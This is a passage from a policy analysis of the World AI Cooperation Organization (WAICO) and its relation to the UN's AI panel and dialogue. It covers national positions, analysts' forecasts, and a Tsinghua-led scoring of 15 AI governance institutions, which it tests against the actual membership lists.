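Developing countries have raised the problem of duplication themselves. At the June meeting, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked the Panel to coordinate with existing UN initiatives and avoid repeating their work. Many of the bloc's members have signed up to WAICO and could reasonably ask the same of it.

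### The United States opposes the UN's role

The United States has objected more formally to the UN bodies than to WAICO. It let the General Assembly create them without a vote in August 2025, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records no American objection. In February 2026, however, when the Assembly was due to appoint the Panel's members, the US representative insisted on a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia.

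According to the United Nations, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia joined China and Russia in voting for the Panel's members.

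That vote fits the Trump administration's wider position. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Axios, 2025). In India the following February, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The administration is still open to some cooperation. *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that State Department official Jacob Helberg is sceptical of supranational bodies but says talks with allies about some security threats are continuing.

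The American position on WAICO is less official. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives". In *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, Stanciuc (2026) considers WAICO the obvious target, but notes that the draft names neither China nor WAICO and that the department hadn't sent it by mid-August. In *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*, Diarra (2026) attributes the story to Reuters.

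In the draft, "duplicative" refers to overlap with American initiatives. The letter is meant to protect Pax Silica, a US-led group focused on AI supply chains, so it doesn't support the claim that WAICO duplicates the UN. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It also reports a US official's warning that countries can't align with both sides, and China's reply that forcing them to choose would hold back global progress.

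The United States has used the duplication argument at the UN in a different case. On the day the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, it also voted on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The measure passed by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. The United States voted against it, arguing that the arrangement duplicated the UN's own efforts. It could well object on similar grounds if WAICO sought formal ties with the UN, but it would need far more support to win a vote.

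### The European Union and India

The EU has consistently supported the UN bodies. Denmark, speaking for the bloc in August 2025, welcomed their creation as a sign that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology. In its *EU Statement* (2026), delivered in June, the EU asked the Panel how it would protect its independence from companies and governments while working with other national, regional and international AI initiatives. The statement doesn't mention WAICO, but it was addressed to the Panel and came four weeks before the signing in Shanghai, so the omission reveals little about the EU's view of the organization.

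India's position is harder to establish from the UN record. The summary of the February vote names every country that voted against the Panel's members or abstained, but not the 117 that supported them. India isn't named, so it either voted in favour or didn't vote. India also isn't among WAICO's published signatories, which could reflect rivalry with China, objections to the agreement or a decision to wait.

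## What do analysts expect WAICO to do to the UN process?

Official statements are consistent with several outcomes, and analysts have predicted most of them. Some expect WAICO to prepare positions for UN negotiations. Others expect it to write the binding rules that the UN can't, to weaken the UN's emphasis on human rights, or to work at a different level from the UN. These forecasts rest on assumptions, since WAICO has no record yet to test them against.

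### A caucus that takes its positions to the UN

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Basu (2026) expects China to use WAICO to build a "preliminary consensus" and then coordinate positions at the UN. He bases this on how China already works, both inside the UN and through informal groups around it. One such group is the Group of Friends, which China leads with Zambia and which Basu says has 80 countries and UN entities. WAICO would add a permanent staff and a yearly meeting to this approach.

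If WAICO is running by early 2027 and its Council agrees that governments shouldn't restrict exports of AI technology for political reasons, thirty-eight delegations could bring that statement to the consultations before the second Global Dialogue. WAICO would then complement the UN process by supplying an agreed position for it to use.

The result might still favour China. A small delegation with no position of its own may find it easier to accept a finished text than to write another, and co-chairs looking for common ground will notice wording that 38 states support. But 38 states are only about a fifth of the UN's membership, so they would need many allies to win a vote.

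Veronika Blablová makes a similar forecast in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. She thinks WAICO may serve China more by giving it "a standing constituency for its UN positions" than by shaping principles directly.

The best reason to doubt that the caucus will be disciplined is Basu's own finding that developing countries had neither explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy nor backed the institutions it proposed. He published this on 21 May 2026, eight weeks before 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement, so the finding about institutions is out of date. The finding about endorsement holds up better, because signing commits a government to very little.

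He also points out that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyberspace has not fully persuaded developing countries to support state control of the internet. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, cites similar evidence from Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. All three take part in China's Digital Silk Road, a programme of technology exports and investment, but their governments have drawn on their own traditions and on EU and UN norms when writing digital rules. Indonesia and Malaysia have since signed up to WAICO, but they may well attend its meetings and take its training places while still voting as they like at the UN.

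### Binding rules that the UN can't make

Magliveras argues that WAICO would become very important if it could produce binding law, since neither of the UN's new AI bodies can. He asks how the UN could then leave WAICO out of the Global Dialogue, and how the Scientific Panel could avoid building on WAICO's work if governments ever told the panel to draft a legal instrument. In his view, WAICO could make binding law without a new treaty, by adopting legally binding principles and guidelines.

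But Magliveras doesn't identify a clause giving WAICO this power. Article 7 of the founding agreement, as he describes it, covers how the Council votes, not whether its decisions bind a member's domestic policy. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but he mentions nothing comparable for WAICO. The functions he lists are to align, coordinate, promote and encourage.

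The Council will presumably be able to bind members on internal business, such as their yearly contributions. If it wanted to make Kenya license AI developers, it would most likely need Kenya's separate consent. A government that disliked a rule could also withdraw under Article 17 with at least a year's notice.

WAICO could still influence national rules without legal power over them. For example, it might pay for a hospital's AI system on condition that the system met a particular technical standard. But the UN's agencies could attach similar conditions to funding for their own projects.

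Governments also show little sign of waiting for binding rules. Magliveras notes that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, and none had ratified it. If states that broadly agree on rights are this slow, WAICO's more varied membership may not be faster.

The UN's mandate could also change. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke, who previously represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says member states could use the coming review of the Global Digital Compact to begin work on an international legal instrument or to end the UN's AI mandate altogether. Oweke expects the review to finish by August 2028. Magliveras is right about what the two bodies can do now, but the gap he expects WAICO to fill could close or become much larger within two years.

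### A parallel institution that weakens human rights

Michael Caster of the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions. Writing for CEIAS, he argues that China's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own digital space, with little regard for international human rights law. This can matter even if WAICO doesn't replace the UN, because organizations shape accepted practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. Members could then promote what they learned in Shanghai in more influential forums.

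His best evidence is China's choice of forums. He says China prefers the government-controlled parts of the Global Digital Compact to processes such as the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society have a larger role. WAICO's design fits that pattern. According to SESEC, the Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations, with no mention of civil society. A group like ARTICLE 19 can take part in the Global Dialogue but has no obvious way into WAICO's Council.

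The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), warns more bluntly that China wants to export norms that ignore human and political rights. Xu (2025), a Beijing-based commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, supports the proposal but describes it in more ambitious terms than China's diplomats do. Xu called it "a pivotal step in reimagining" the international architecture of AI, which suggests a larger role than supplementing the UN process.

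Basu suggests that values might spread through technology. For example, a Chinese company's language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever a customer used it. A ministry that learned to use AI through WAICO could end up with such a model without voting for a Chinese position on censorship. Blablová likewise expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

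This is a serious concern, but it isn't specific to WAICO. Chinese models are already popular because they are cheap and their developers often publish the weights, the numerical settings that let others run and modify a model. A government with enough skill could retrain one to answer questions about protests, so good capacity-building might reduce the problem. Studies have also found some Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models.

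The claim that WAICO will weaken the UN is harder to support than the claim that it will do little for human rights. Caster addresses his warning mainly to Europe, whose influence he thinks China is competing for, and MP-IDSA says WAICO could grow into an alternative regime "vis-à-vis the West". But a challenge to the West need not weaken the UN, since much of WAICO's membership could dislike European rules and still want the UN to succeed, as Brazil's statement in June suggests. Caster also calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

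The Strategist also gives a reason to expect WAICO to fail. China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries supported it, and even countries that had argued for binding rules stayed away. The comparison would be good if WAICO tried to impose law. But it has already proved a poor guide to whether states will join, because WAICO attracted 38 founding members in under four months. Membership requires much less of them than an arms control treaty would.

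### Different work at different levels

In *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House expects a division of labour. Under a proposal from the Geneva session for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", the UN would link existing AI initiatives instead of regulating AI itself. Chatham House says this approach cannot constrain the United States or China, or compete with WAICO and the US-led Pax Silica. It says the approach would work best on technical interoperability, meaning methods that let different countries' rules and systems work together.

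At the session, Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House thinks countries could achieve it with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. A Kenyan company might then test a medical AI system once and show the results to regulators in several countries, instead of paying for separate certifications as it would have to now.

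The forecast depends on technical work being less political than the contest between the great powers. That is plausible for the format of an incident report but less so for categories of risk, because governments may disagree about whether the danger is uncensored political speech or censorship.

The levels also overlap more than Chatham House acknowledges. Article 3 of WAICO's founding agreement includes promoting interoperability, so WAICO and the UN could both write the same sort of technical guidance. Chatham House also expects the UN to be most useful to countries outside the great-power rivalry, and most of WAICO's members are such countries. If Kenya and Indonesia adopt one set of categories through WAICO and their neighbours adopt another through the UN, the UN will have more work translating between them.

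The Dialogue of Dialogues could include WAICO among the initiatives it connects. That would suit both sides, because WAICO could keep its own programme while sharing its methods with non-member states. But the UN would have to keep supporting the idea. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General couldn't abolish the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created, but could give it less priority.

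### Fifteen institutions on one scale

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to compare WAICO with its rivals more systematically. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team used public documents to code 15 international AI instruments and institutions, including laws, declarations and organizations, by who may join, how much institutional structure each has and which principles it emphasizes.

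They gave each principle a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined five of them into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A high score means that an institution leans towards sovereignty and development, and a low one that it leans towards rights and safety. A separate formalization score measures how much of an organization is in place. An institution earns a point for having each of five things: a published charter, a permanent staff, a budget, rules for making decisions and a settled list of members. Some of the results were:

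| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Formalization (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | BRICS members | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | States that share its values | −1.0 | 4 |
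| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

WAICO and the UN bodies both received the maximum scores for openness to members (1) and, on a separate measure, emphasis on development (2). The two-point gap between them therefore comes mostly from how they treat the other principles. Guey and colleagues attribute the UN's position near the centre to the way it combines development with human rights.

The researchers conclude that WAICO would be the first established organization to combine open membership, no test of values and a development-first agenda. That conclusion depends a little on where the line is drawn on their index. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a document that fully emphasized all five would score +1, not zero. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every state, has that score. It is only half a point below China's 2023 initiative, but the researchers place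 the initiative in the same corner as WAICO and UNESCO near the centre.

The study supports three readings of WAICO. WAICO is well placed as a *competitor* to Western-led groups because it offers membership to states that those groups might not admit. Its role as a *complement* to the UN is "plausible but not assured". Both are open to all, and China presents the UN as the main venue for global rules, but they could compete for developing countries' loyalty. The researchers think WAICO fits best as a *coordinator*, "a caucus with an address" that would gather developing countries, help them agree on a position and take it to larger forums.

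This scholarly case from Beijing for complementarity is more cautious than the one China's officials make. It is also close to Basu's forecast, although he is much less happy about it. The agreement is some evidence, but the findings aren't independent, since Guey and colleagues cite Basu for China's statements about the UN, and Magliveras cites him for the idea that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions.

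The readings can also be true together. WAICO could compete with GPAI for members while giving the UN a negotiating text.

### Testing the study against the actual members

Guey and colleagues finished their draft in June 2026, before the founding agreement was public, so they scored WAICO on China's promises and gave it one point out of five for formalization. The agreement now provides for everything on their list, which would give WAICO five points on paper, more than the three they gave the UN bodies. A stricter count would give it two, for the charter and the voting rules, because it has no known staff or approved budget, and its membership won't be settled until the agreement takes effect and more signatories ratify.

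The researchers also made three predictions. One was that WAICO's membership would lean towards developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, which it does. None of the 37 signatories on SESEC's list belongs to the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that hosts GPAI. Some signatories do have links to Western-led efforts. Kenya was a founding member of the US-launched network of AI safety institutes, and Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention.

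The analysts were also right, at least in the text, that WAICO would set no political condition for membership, since Article 10 contains no criteria. This was their easiest prediction, because China had already advertised WAICO as open to all. The harder test will come when the Council first considers an applicant that China dislikes.

OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists GPAI's membership conditions: a commitment to the OECD's AI principles, an active role in advancing AI grounded in human rights, and the ability to nominate experts. But these seem to concern a country's AI policy more than its political system. GPAI (2026) welcomed Saudi Arabia as a member and reaffirmed the importance of "shared values" in the same statement.

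The last prediction was that few countries would belong to both WAICO and GPAI. The OECD lists 46 member countries in GPAI, plus the EU, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are also among WAICO's 37 named signatories. The 38th signatory, which has not been named, could raise the total to four. If 37 of the UN's 193 members had signed at random, about nine would have been in GPAI, so the overlap is small.

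The overlap between GPAI and WAICO is low because all 38 OECD members are in GPAI and none has signed up to WAICO. Guey and colleagues would take the low overlap as a sign that states are choosing opposite sides, but the membership lists suggest a less sharp division. GPAI has only eight other member countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Three of them have signed up to WAICO, compared with 34 of the 147 UN members (23%) that belong to neither the OECD nor GPAI. Eight countries are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign that GPAI membership keeps governments outside the OECD from signing up to WAICO.
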